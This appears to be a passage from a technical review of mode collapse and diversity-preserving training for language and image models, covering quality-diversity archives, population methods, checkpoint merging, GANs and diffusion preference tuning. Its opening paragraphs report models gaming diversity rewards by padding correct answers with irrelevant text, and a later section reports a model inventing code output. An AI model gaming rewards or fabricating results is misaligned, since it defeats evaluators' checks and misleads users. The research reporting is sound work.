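A gate or a product prevents a bad answer from earning much for being unusual, but it does not stop a model from adding something irrelevant to a good answer. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used DQO to train a model on school arithmetic with a checker that scored only the final result. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. In one answer, it correctly counted a girl's coins and then started a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. Such answers still received full marks, and the extra text made them look more different from one another.

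Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity credit by the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The model then added irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. For example, after working out how long a man named Bobby spent on breaks, it made up a second problem about his dog. Scoring the entire answer with a reward model stopped the padding, and the DQO results on arithmetic come from that setup. But this gives up the main advantage of a checker, which is that it can't accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive.

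Rewards based on wording are especially easy to game. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics, the model often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, below plain GRPO's 23.4%. In chat, the same reward produced good win rates but only 3.59 different answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports language switching, which is why MoDA has a language penalty. The penalty needed a much higher weight for GLM-4-9B than for the other models.

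Length can distort the reward in both directions. A reward for distinct words can favour short answers. *Diverse, not Short* controls for length during training and reports more varied wording and meaning on four creative tasks, with quality falling slightly or improving. Longer answers have more room for differences that users may not want. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says not to include the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names three different shops in four answers, but each answer includes several lines of reasons. Two answers recommend the same shop, and the researchers count their different reasons as meaningful variety, even though the user asked for no reasoning.

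MoDA's length penalty did not solve this problem either. Its reward model gave long answers higher scores, and GLM-4-9B learned to open with needless phrases about being a model. Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it scored before MoDA training.

### Stories with the same shape

A diversity reward can also work as intended and still fail to measure what makes stories feel alike. For example, four stories with different settings and characters may all open with the weather and end in reconciliation.

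*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, reports an example of this in uniform emotional arcs and openings. The abstract does not name the diversity-preserving training methods behind the result, so the result is not evidence against DARLING, DQO or MoDA specifically. But it casts doubt on evaluations that rely on wording and embedding distance, as most of DQO's and MoDA's do.

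One approach is to reward variety in the features that matter to readers. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model further on creative writing, then rewards it for producing groups of stories that differ from one another in genre, style, tone and named entities while maintaining basic quality. *DPWriter* (2026) has the model plan each story in explicit steps, makes the plans branch before the writing starts, and rewards groups whose results differ. It reports more diversity than earlier methods without a loss of quality.

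A reward for varying listed features preserves diversity only in those features. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* names four, which don't include emotional arc or type of opening, so a model could vary all four and still write stories that share the same arc and type of opening.

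## Training populations and archives of solutions

Rewarding a model for variety among its own samples can't reinforce an approach that has stopped appearing in them. Some researchers therefore keep good solutions in an archive outside the model, or spread different approaches across several models. Both ideas come from quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of good solutions that behave differently from one another.

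### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites. In one of their examples, an engineer wants fast robots of many heights and weights. Speed is the measure of quality, and height and weight are the behaviour descriptors, the features in which the solutions should differ. The search works as follows:

1. The engineer divides each descriptor into ranges, which gives a grid of cells such as "tall and light".
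2. The program generates some random designs and measures the speed, height and weight of each.
3. Each design goes into the cell that matches its height and weight. If several belong in one cell, only the fastest stays there, as that cell's elite.
4. The program picks an elite at random and makes a changed copy of it, sometimes mixing in parts of another elite.
5. It measures the copy and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower design. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

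An ordinary search for the fastest robot would discard a tall, heavy design with a speed of 2 as soon as it found a small one with a speed of 10. MAP-Elites keeps the slow design until it finds a faster robot that is also tall and heavy. A changed copy of a robot can belong in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of robot can help with another. Some cells may stay empty because no such robot is possible or because the search never found one.

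The method needs a lot of computation. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that filling the grid takes many evaluations. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. If each descriptor is divided into ten ranges, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. If each cell holds an 8-billion-parameter language model stored at two bytes per parameter, 100 cells take up 1.6 terabytes. Fixing the number of cells in advance avoids this growth, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that the cells then become so large that a small change to a solution rarely reaches a new cell.

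### Breeding specialist models

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, stored whole language models in the cells of archives. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one each for coding, database queries and operating-system tasks. Each skill had its own archive, where the score on that skill measured quality and the scores on the other two served as descriptors. Each descriptor was divided into 15 ranges, so an archive had 225 cells.

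New models came from merging, which needs no further gradient training. A specialist's task vector τ is the difference between its weights and those of the original model. The weights of a child of two parents are

θ_child = θ_original + [ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] · τ₁ + [ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] · τ₂

where ω₁ and ω₂ are random numbers. Merging alone can only recombine the three specialists, so a mutation step also rescales components of the child's task vector at random. After 1,200 generations, the archives held hundreds of models. Kuroki and colleagues then merged the best model from each archive into one. It averaged 52.4% on the three skills, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the data together and 46.7% for a plain average of the specialists.

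Most of this gain doesn't depend on the archives, since an evolutionary search without such a grid reached 51.6%. The experiment also provides little evidence about mode collapse. Its descriptors are test scores, so two models count as different if one is better at databases and the other at coding, even if both always solve a given problem the same way.

### EliteReplay

An archive is much cheaper if it holds answers instead of models. Moussa and colleagues, who introduced the count of correct strategies and the retention measure described earlier, build such an archive before reinforcement learning starts. They then train the model on it throughout the run. Their method, EliteReplay, writes database queries in the language SQL, and a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. The archive covers 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions:

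1. The frozen base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, writes eight queries for each question, and the program keeps the correct ones.
2. A separate language model, the labeler, reads a sample of these queries and draws up a list of 24 general approaches, such as "join with filter" or "existence check".
3. Each question gets its own grid. A query's cell depends on its approach and on structural features such as joins and subqueries.
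4. For each new attempt, the program picks an approach that the question's archive lacks. It shows the base model this approach, usually with a correct query that works differently, and asks for a new query.
5. A correct result goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. If the cell is occupied, the shorter query stays.

The search produced 72,000 queries, of which 38,139 were correct. The initial samples occupied 1,132 cells, and the search raised that number to 2,708. From these, the researchers chose 1,500 queries covering 780 questions.

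Training then minimises

(1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_replay

The replay loss L_replay is the average of −(1/|y|) · log π(y | x) over a batch of archived queries, where |y| is the length of query y. This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, adjusted for length, so it can raise the probability of an archived query even if the model has stopped producing that kind of query. The weight μ was 0.05. After training, the model answers without using the archive.

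#### Results on database queries

The table gives results on BIRD, the benchmark that supplied the models' training questions. MaxRL is a competing method that gives correct answers more weight on questions the model rarely solves.

| Training | pass@128 | Correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
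| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

EliteReplay's lead over MaxRL in pass@128 is too small to mean much. It is about 17 of 1,534 questions, and scores ranged from 73.1% to 74.8% across the four replay weights that Moussa and colleagues tried. The difference in strategies is much larger. EliteReplay retained 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while GRPO, MaxRL, DPH-F and SetPO, which rewards varied groups of answers, retained 34% to 39%. On Spider, whose databases were not in the training data, EliteReplay produced 9.4 correct strategies per question, compared with 5.3 for the best of those four methods.

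Replay accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. Replaying 1,500 correct samples from the base model, with no search for unusual ones, raised the count from 3.0 to 7.4. The quality-diversity search added another 1.7. Replay also has to continue during reinforcement learning, because a model fine-tuned on the archive beforehand lost the extra strategies once GRPO began.

EliteReplay gained variety with little loss of accuracy on single attempts. Its pass@1 was 52.5%, compared with 25.3% for the base model and 52% to 56% across the trained models in the main comparison. On MATH-500, which is unrelated to databases, its pass@1 was 35.5%, compared with 28.3% for the base model. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay works as rehearsal and reduces forgetting outside the training subject, but they did not test this explanation.

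Some of the counted strategies may be faulty queries that happened to return the right result. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the least common element in a group of molecules. Two of the three printed queries count atoms, while the third counts each atom once per recorded connection. The third query can return the same answer as the others on one database and a different answer on another.

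#### Ambiguous questions

A question about the average earnings of poker players could mean averaging the individual earnings or looking up an average already stored in the database. AmbiQT is a benchmark of such questions, each with two valid readings. Moussa and colleagues measured how often 128 samples included a correct query for each reading.

| Model | Both readings covered |
|---|---|
| Base model | 37.0% |
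| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best other trained model | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |

EliteReplay covered both readings far more often than the other trained models but less often than the base model. Part of the remaining loss may come from the archive accepting only queries that matched a single reference result. The archive could therefore hold many ways to compute one reading, but no second reading with a different result.

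All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, trained mainly on one kind of task. SQL suits the method unusually well because a program can check a query and parse its structure.

### A population without a grid

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis replace the grid with a continuous score, the Soft QD Score. They compare each solution to a lamp in the space of behaviours. Better solutions shine more brightly, and their light fades with distance. The score adds up the strongest light reaching each point in the space, so a second lamp in the same place adds nothing unless it is brighter.

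The exact score is hard to compute, so they maximise a lower bound on it, given here without a constant factor:

S = Σ f_n − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i · f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / ℓ²)

Here f_n is the quality of solution n, b_n is its list of descriptors, and ℓ sets how far apart two solutions must be before they stop competing. For two solutions of quality 1, the total is 1 if their descriptors are identical, 1.63 if they are a distance ℓ apart, and almost 2 if they are far apart.

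In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, the algorithm needs to calculate directly how a change in a solution affects its behaviour. That is impossible when the behaviour results from a robot moving through a simulator or a language model sampling tokens. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by turning the score into an ordinary reward. Their method, Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), requires descriptors that add up over time, such as how long a robot's foot touches the ground. If m is the vector of descriptor signals at one step and r is the task reward, the reward for policy k is

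r_k = W_k · r + c_k · m

The vector c_k points away from the other policies:

c_k = Σ_{i≠k} (2√(f_k · f_i) / ℓ²) · exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖² / ℓ²) · (b_k − b_i)

Suppose two policies both have a quality of 1, ℓ is 1, and the only descriptor is the share of code in their answers, which is 0.3 for one policy and 0.1 for the other. The policy that writes more code gets a bonus of 0.38 per unit of code, and the other gets an equal penalty, so they move apart. These weights change as the population changes. Policies that behave identically aren't pushed apart, so the method relies on small initial differences.

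#### Dropping the exact quality weight

W_k is the amount by which the total S rises when policy k gets slightly better:

W_k = 1 − ½ · Σ_{i≠k} √(f_i / f_k) · exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖² / ℓ²)

This weight can be negative. If four equally good policies behave identically, each has a W of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so training would reward them for doing the task badly. The same problem arises when a weak policy is paired with a strong one. If two policies behave identically and have qualities of 1 and 0.16, the total is 0.76. If the weaker policy's quality falls to 0.04, the total rises to 0.84.

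The incentive comes from approximating the Soft QD Score with a lower bound. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the true score never falls when a solution improves. But the lower bound subtracts an overlap for every pair of policies, so it subtracts too much when several crowd together, as they often do early in training.

When Hedayatian and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with the exact weight W_k, all three runs collapsed, and the best policies averaged a score of 282. With W_k fixed at 1, they averaged 8,336. RePPO therefore fixes the weight at 1, limits how strongly it pushes for diversity, and uses PPO for the updates. As a result, it no longer follows the gradient of the population score exactly.

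#### Five writing styles

The language-model experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and IBM's Granite-4.1-3B-Base. Each population had five members that shared one frozen model and differed only in a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The members trained on 5,584 competition-style mathematics problems for 100 rounds, and each member produced 1,024 solutions per round. Four descriptors measured how much each solution used Python code, self-checking, mathematical notation, and lists and headings. Wrong solutions scored zero on all four, so a member could not become distinctive by making mistakes.

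The table compares RePPO with five members trained independently with PPO. The Vendi Score measures how much the members' average descriptors differ, from 1 for identical members to 5. For pass@40, each member contributed eight answers.

| Model and training | pass@1 | Vendi Score | pass@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 71.5% |
| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 79.3% |
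| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 79.1% |

RePPO made the members clearly different but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A simple classifier could match more than 80% of solutions to the right member out of five, compared with about 40% to 50% for independent training. But the populations did not solve more problems. When the Qwen3 members had to count the ways to seat six girls and two boys with the boys together, all five treated the boys as one unit, but one member wrote a numbered list, another wrote plain prose, and another added Python code at the end.

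In Atari games, separating a population can uncover better strategies when the descriptors concern the task itself. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the descriptors were the player's horizontal position and depth. Independently trained policies all patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five RePPO populations, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

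### Averaging checkpoints

Developers often save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during a single training run. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that averaging an early and a late checkpoint can recover much of what fine-tuning loses:

w_merged = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late

When Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were fine-tuned on rephrased mathematics problems for ten passes through the data, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k peaked early and then fell. Averaging the checkpoint from the first pass with a later one recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k and raised pass@1 above that of the later checkpoint.

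Dang and colleagues explain this by how success rates vary between problems. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass@4 is 94%. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, its average pass@1 is still 50%, but its average pass@4 is only 67%. Fine-tuning pushed success rates towards these extremes, because the model settled on one answer per problem, right or wrong. Raising the temperature made the rates more even but lowered their average, while merging made them more even and raised their average.

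The merged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the final checkpoint on MATH500 when a vote or a reward model chose among many answers. Merged models were also better starting points for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint. The evidence is mostly from very small models, though merging improved pass@1 and pass@k in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model. These gains are in the chance of a correct answer, so they don't show that merging restores different ways of solving the same problem.

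In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combine models by layer instead of averaging them. They take the layers nearest the input from a tuned model and the rest from its base model, with no further training. They tested every possible split for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on translation, summaries, stories and dialogue. At almost every split, the combined model's answers varied more in meaning than the tuned model's.

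The combined models usually balanced diversity and quality better than changing the temperature did. But Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summaries, where variety in meaning is often undesirable. They also prompted the tuned models without the usual chat format, which probably explains why tuned Qwen scored below its base model on quality. They warn that combined models may lose some of the safety behaviour learned in tuning.

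### Diversity across models and within one model

A population can be diverse even if each member always gives the same answer. If each of five models has its own coffee joke, someone who samples from all five gets five jokes, but someone with access to only one still hears the same joke every time. For a population that answers each request with a randomly chosen member, the entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

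H(answers) = average entropy within a member + information about which member answered

If five models in a population each always tell a different joke, the population's entropy is log 5, and all of it comes from differences between members. A single model that tells all five jokes equally often has the same entropy, but it comes from variation within the model. RePPO's Vendi Score compares the members' average styles, so it measures only differences between members, whereas EliteReplay's count of strategies measures variety within one model.

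| Method | Extra work | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CycleQD | Fine-tuning three specialists, then creating and testing 1,200 merged models | One merged model, or a selection from the archives |
| EliteReplay | 72,000 queries and their labels, then replay alongside GRPO | One model |
| RePPO, five members | Five training runs that share statistics | One shared model with five adapters |
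| Checkpoint averaging | Storing an early checkpoint | One model |

These computing requirements are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and tasks. EliteReplay's search adds substantially to a short run, since the GRPO stage itself generated 102,400 answers. RePPO's populations generated 512,000 solutions, five times as many as a single member would. The adapters keep storage down, however, because each Qwen3 adapter has 35 million parameters, about 2% as many as the shared model.

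A service could use a population by sending each request to a random member, or to every member when the user wants several options. A developer could also fine-tune one model on answers from all the members, but the EliteReplay experiments suggest that later reinforcement learning would narrow that model's outputs again unless training continued to include the varied answers.

### Who chooses the descriptors

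Mouret and Clune consider it an advantage that users choose the dimensions in which solutions vary. For language models, researchers or another model have so far made that choice. Moussa and colleagues told their labeler to describe how a query works and to ignore wording and formatting. Hedayatian and colleagues chose descriptors that mostly concern presentation. As a result, EliteReplay preserved different query structures, while RePPO produced members with different writing styles.

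A population can also satisfy its descriptors in useless ways. On a simulated four-legged robot, the descriptors recorded how long each foot touched the ground. Archive methods filled many cells with policies that kept the robot almost still with different legs in the air. In the language-model experiment, one Qwen3 member included Python code in 92% of its solutions. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the code's real output only about half the time.

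Because EliteReplay measures quality by length and keeps only the shortest correct query in each cell, it also discards longer queries that run faster or are easier to read. Adding speed as a descriptor would protect the faster queries but would multiply the number of cells. For stories or advice, where no program can parse the structure or check the result, a developer would need a language model or human readers to supply both the descriptors and the judgements of quality. Biases in those judgements, such as a preference for typical text, would affect which answers enter the archive.

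## Image generators: adversarial training and preference tuning

Mode collapse was a familiar problem in image generation years before chatbots. Its first known cause was adversarial training, a method that makes two neural networks compete and doesn't involve human preferences. Many later image generators use diffusion, which handles varied data much better, but preference tuning can narrow their outputs again.

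### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an image came from the training data. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

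E[log D(real image)] + E[log(1 − D(generated image))]

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives each image the score

D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_generator(x)]

In theory the game has a single solution: the generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator gives every image a 50% chance of being real. The convergence proof assumes that training can set the generator's distribution directly and that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step. Real training adjusts neural network weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof doesn't apply in that case.

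Suppose half the training images are cats and half are dogs, and each generated animal looks perfectly real. The table gives the best discriminator's scores for several generators, and each generator's best response if that discriminator then stayed fixed.

| Generator's output | Score for a cat | Score for a dog | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cats | 36% | 83% | Only dogs |
| Only dogs | 100% | 33% | Only cats |
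| Only cats | 33% | 100% | Only dogs |
| Half cats, half dogs | 50% | 50% | Any mixture |

The generator scores best by producing only the animal that the discriminator currently scores higher. The discriminator then learns to score that animal lower, and the generator switches to the other. When the generator is producing 90% cats, its best response is to switch to only dogs, but this roughly doubles the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data, from 0.10 to 0.22. The generator can drift away from even the correct mixture, because once every image scores 50%, all mixtures do equally well until the discriminator adjusts.

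*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) reports this cycling in a test with eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never gave significant probability to more than one at a time. The paper describes each generator update as a partial collapse towards the output the discriminator rates highest.

### Judging several images together

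A discriminator that judges images one at a time has no way to notice that they are all the same. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) add this information with minibatch discrimination. The discriminator computes a table of features M for each image in a batch, then adds up its closeness to the others for each row b of the table:

o_b(i) = Σ_j exp(−‖M_{i,b} − M_{j,b}‖)

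The discriminator's later layers take these sums as extra inputs. Near-copies have high sums, so the discriminator can reject them even if each one looks real.

With this method, people could tell generated handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but this tests realism more than variety. Removing the extra features also caused a very large drop in the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many categories. However, a generator that made only one convincing picture per category would still score very well. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) reports further gains from a simpler layer based on the standard deviation across a batch.

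*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a still simpler change, called packing. The discriminator receives m images joined into one input, either all real or all generated, and gives them a single score. Only its input layer has to grow. If the generator makes only dogs, the best discriminator gives a single dog a score of 33%, a pair of dogs 20% and a set of four dogs 6%.

Packing penalises missing modes more than modes generated at the wrong frequency. Suppose one generator leaves out a fifth of the kinds of image in the data, while another makes half the kinds 40% too often and the other half 40% too rarely. Both have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the data for single images, but for pairs of images the distance rises to 0.36 for the first generator and 0.24 for the second.

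### Anticipating the discriminator

Unrolled training, the remedy of Metz and colleagues, changes the generator's update instead:

1. The program simulates K updates of the discriminator against the current generator.
2. It scores the generator against the simulated discriminator.
3. It calculates how a change in the generator would alter that score, including through the discriminator's K updates.
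4. It updates the generator, and gives the real discriminator one ordinary update.

In the example, the calculation takes into account that the score for dogs would fall from 83% towards 33% if the generator made only dogs. Updating the discriminator more often would not have the same effect, because the generator's updates would still be calculated as if each version of the discriminator were fixed.

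Metz and colleagues tested the method on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible modes. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, an ordinary GAN produced 31 modes on average, and ten unrolling steps raised this to 327. Each step adds computation, and about two thirds of the modes were still missing.

Lin and colleagues compared the remedies on the same kind of data, taking the figures for unrolling from earlier papers. The table shows the average number of modes found in three set-ups.

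| Training | Large networks | Small networks, discriminator half the generator's size | Small networks, discriminator a quarter of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 79 | 488 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 837 | 264 |
| Unrolled GAN | 49 | 817 | 327 |
| Packing, two images | 1,000 | 841 | 485 |
| Packing, four images | 1,000 | 820 | 667 |

Packing did best overall, but the large differences between columns make any single ranking unreliable. Minibatch discrimination was nearly as good as packing in the middle column, but in the first column its training was very unstable and it did worse than an ordinary GAN. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary GANs can cover all 1,000 modes if the discriminator is large enough.

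### The Wasserstein distance

A good discriminator can also stop providing a useful signal. If generated images never coincide with real ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is log 2 however far apart they are, so a small improvement in the generator doesn't reduce it. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces this divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two parallel lines of points, this distance is 0.5 when the lines are 0.5 apart and 0.1 when they are 0.1 apart, so it falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

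A network called the critic estimates the distance by maximising

E[f(real image)] − E[f(generated image)]

where f is the critic's score and can't change faster than a set rate as the image changes. Unlike a discriminator, the critic still provides a usable signal when training brings it close to its best response. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training it that far makes mode collapse impossible, since collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed opponent.

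Their algorithm only approximates this, by updating the critic five times for each generator update. It limits how fast the score can change by clipping the critic's weights, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do so. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient.

Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in their experiments with bedroom pictures, but they judged this by looking at samples rather than counting modes. Lin and colleagues counted modes and found that a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty and small networks produced 314 of the 1,000 digit combinations. Packing two images raised this to 928. The argument that collapse is impossible therefore doesn't carry over to a critic that is limited in size or only partly trained.

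*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* still called consistently stable training an open problem. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that training with a regularised loss comparing real and generated images converges when it starts near a solution. Their model outperformed StyleGAN2 on four datasets, including the stacked digits. Mode dropping now looks manageable on such benchmarks, but the proof does not cover training that starts far from a solution.

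### Why diffusion covers more modes

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε

The network takes the noisy image as input and learns to predict the noise, or an equivalent quantity, at every noise level. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

Every training image contributes to this loss, and no opponent changes the target. Suppose an image is a single number, −1 for a cat and +1 for a dog, with both equally common. When noise makes the original unrecognisable, the best prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. A model that generated only dogs would predict +1 and have an error of 2. Leaving out cats therefore raises the loss throughout training, whereas in a GAN it can temporarily be the generator's best response to the discriminator.

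Metz and colleagues class diffusion with methods that maximise the likelihood of the data or a lower bound on it, which relates diffusion to the forward KL divergence used in language-model pretraining. They also note that GANs usually miss part of the distribution even when their loss targets a mode-covering divergence. This suggests that diffusion's fixed training target matters as well as the choice of divergence. A fixed target doesn't guarantee full coverage, since a network of limited size can still learn rare images badly.

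### Guidance

Users rarely sample a diffusion model's distribution as it stands. In classifier-free guidance, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = unprompted + w · (prompted − unprompted)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prompted prediction. A larger w makes images match the prompt more clearly but reduces their variety. Guidance samples images approximately in proportion to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w, where p(x) is the image's probability without a prompt. Suppose portraits of dogs and pictures of dogs half hidden in grass are equally common, but p("a dog" | x) is 0.9 for the portraits and 0.6 for the others. Portraits then make up 60% of the output at w = 1, 77% at w = 3 and 95% at w = 7.5.

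The approximation isn't exact, because guidance acts at every noise level, but it shows why the most recognisable examples dominate the outputs. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature in a language model, and the user can undo it by reducing w. As with temperature, a fair comparison of two models requires the same setting for both.

### Preference mode collapse

Preference tuning for images works much as it does for text, with a reward model that scores each image. Chen, Hu and colleagues define preference mode collapse as a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026).

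One study examined FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, with a reward model called HPS-v2.1, which gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. For a prompt about minimalism, the reward model gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image that a person rated poorly. Models tuned on such scores produced overexposed images in a uniform style. They drew nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people and did not follow requests for dark lighting or black and white.

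To measure the problem, the researchers built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four features:

- **Faces:** the average similarity between face embeddings, where lower is better.
- **Style:** how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images resemble, relative to a separate set of real paintings.
- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap between images made from the same prompt.
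- **Tone:** the combined spread of brightness, contrast and saturation.

Most of these prompts specify the feature the image should have, such as a Rococo style, so the benchmark largely tests whether a model can still produce different things on request. Only the layout measure compares multiple outputs from the same prompt, as most diversity tests for language models do.

#### Correcting the reward

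HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Their method, Directional Decoupling Alignment (D²-Align), learns a similar correction as a vector b in the embedding space:

1. With the generator frozen, the program adds b to the prompt's embedding e to get e₊ and subtracts it to get e₋, then rescales both to length 1.
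2. It forms a corrected embedding, e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.
3. It adjusts b to raise the average corrected score of the frozen generator's images.
4. It then freezes b and tunes the generator on the corrected score.

Apart from the rescaling, setting ω = 1.5 moves the embedding by 2b. Chen and colleagues say this removes the reward model's bias, but step 3 uses no new human judgements and no measure of diversity. One possible explanation is that b makes the reward more favourable to images the original generator already produces, which weakens the incentive to move towards the glossy style.

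The table compares D²-Align with three other ways of tuning FLUX on the same reward model. The last row uses DanceGRPO's training procedure with the corrected reward.

| Model | HPS score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
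| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The two models with the highest HPS scores produced the least varied images on all four features, while D²-Align's images were more varied than those of the original FLUX. Twenty human evaluators saw the same pattern when they chose the model that best showed the requested range of styles. D²-Align received 37.3% of their choices, FLUX 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. In a separate test of overall preference, D²-Align received 48.2% of choices among the five models.

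D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, so some of its advantage could come from changing the model less. The run in the last row controls for this by using DanceGRPO's own training settings, and it still recovers the lost variety. But its HPS score is only slightly higher than untuned FLUX's, so the corrected reward may also preserve variety partly by limiting how much tuning raises the original reward.

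The choice of reward mattered for the other methods too. When the researchers added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316. This supports their view that the reward model's biases cause much of the collapse.

### Rewarding rare images and protecting the early steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, point to a problem that would remain even with an unbiased reward. If w_k is the share of images in mode k and r̄_k their average reward, their simplified model of training is

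dw_k/dt = w_k · (r̄_k − average reward)

The mode with the highest average reward eventually takes over, even if the difference is small. If two modes start with equal shares and average rewards of 1 and 0.9, the first reaches a 99% share after about 46 units of time.

Liu and colleagues add a bonus for rare images, much like the group-based diversity rewards for text. A program clusters the images made from one prompt by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its cluster. If 12 of 16 images fall in one cluster and four in another, the bonuses are 1.15 and 2. During training, they multiply the bonus by a fixed weight and add it to the quality score.

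Liu and colleagues' other change is specific to diffusion. They replace the usual KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty and apply it mainly to the early steps of noise removal, which settle an image's overall structure. In their measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The KL penalty is weakest in the early steps because, unlike the Wasserstein penalty, it divides each deviation from the reference model by the noise variance, which is largest then. Quadrupling the variance cuts the KL penalty for the same deviation to a quarter.

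Across two image generators and two reward models, the combined method produced 13% to 18% more semantic diversity than other GRPO-based tuning at matched quality. This doesn't show that the generators kept all of their original variety.

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses preference pairs instead. Its method penalises changes to the model more strongly in some directions than in others. It kept more visual and semantic diversity than standard DPO throughout training, and the gap widened over time.

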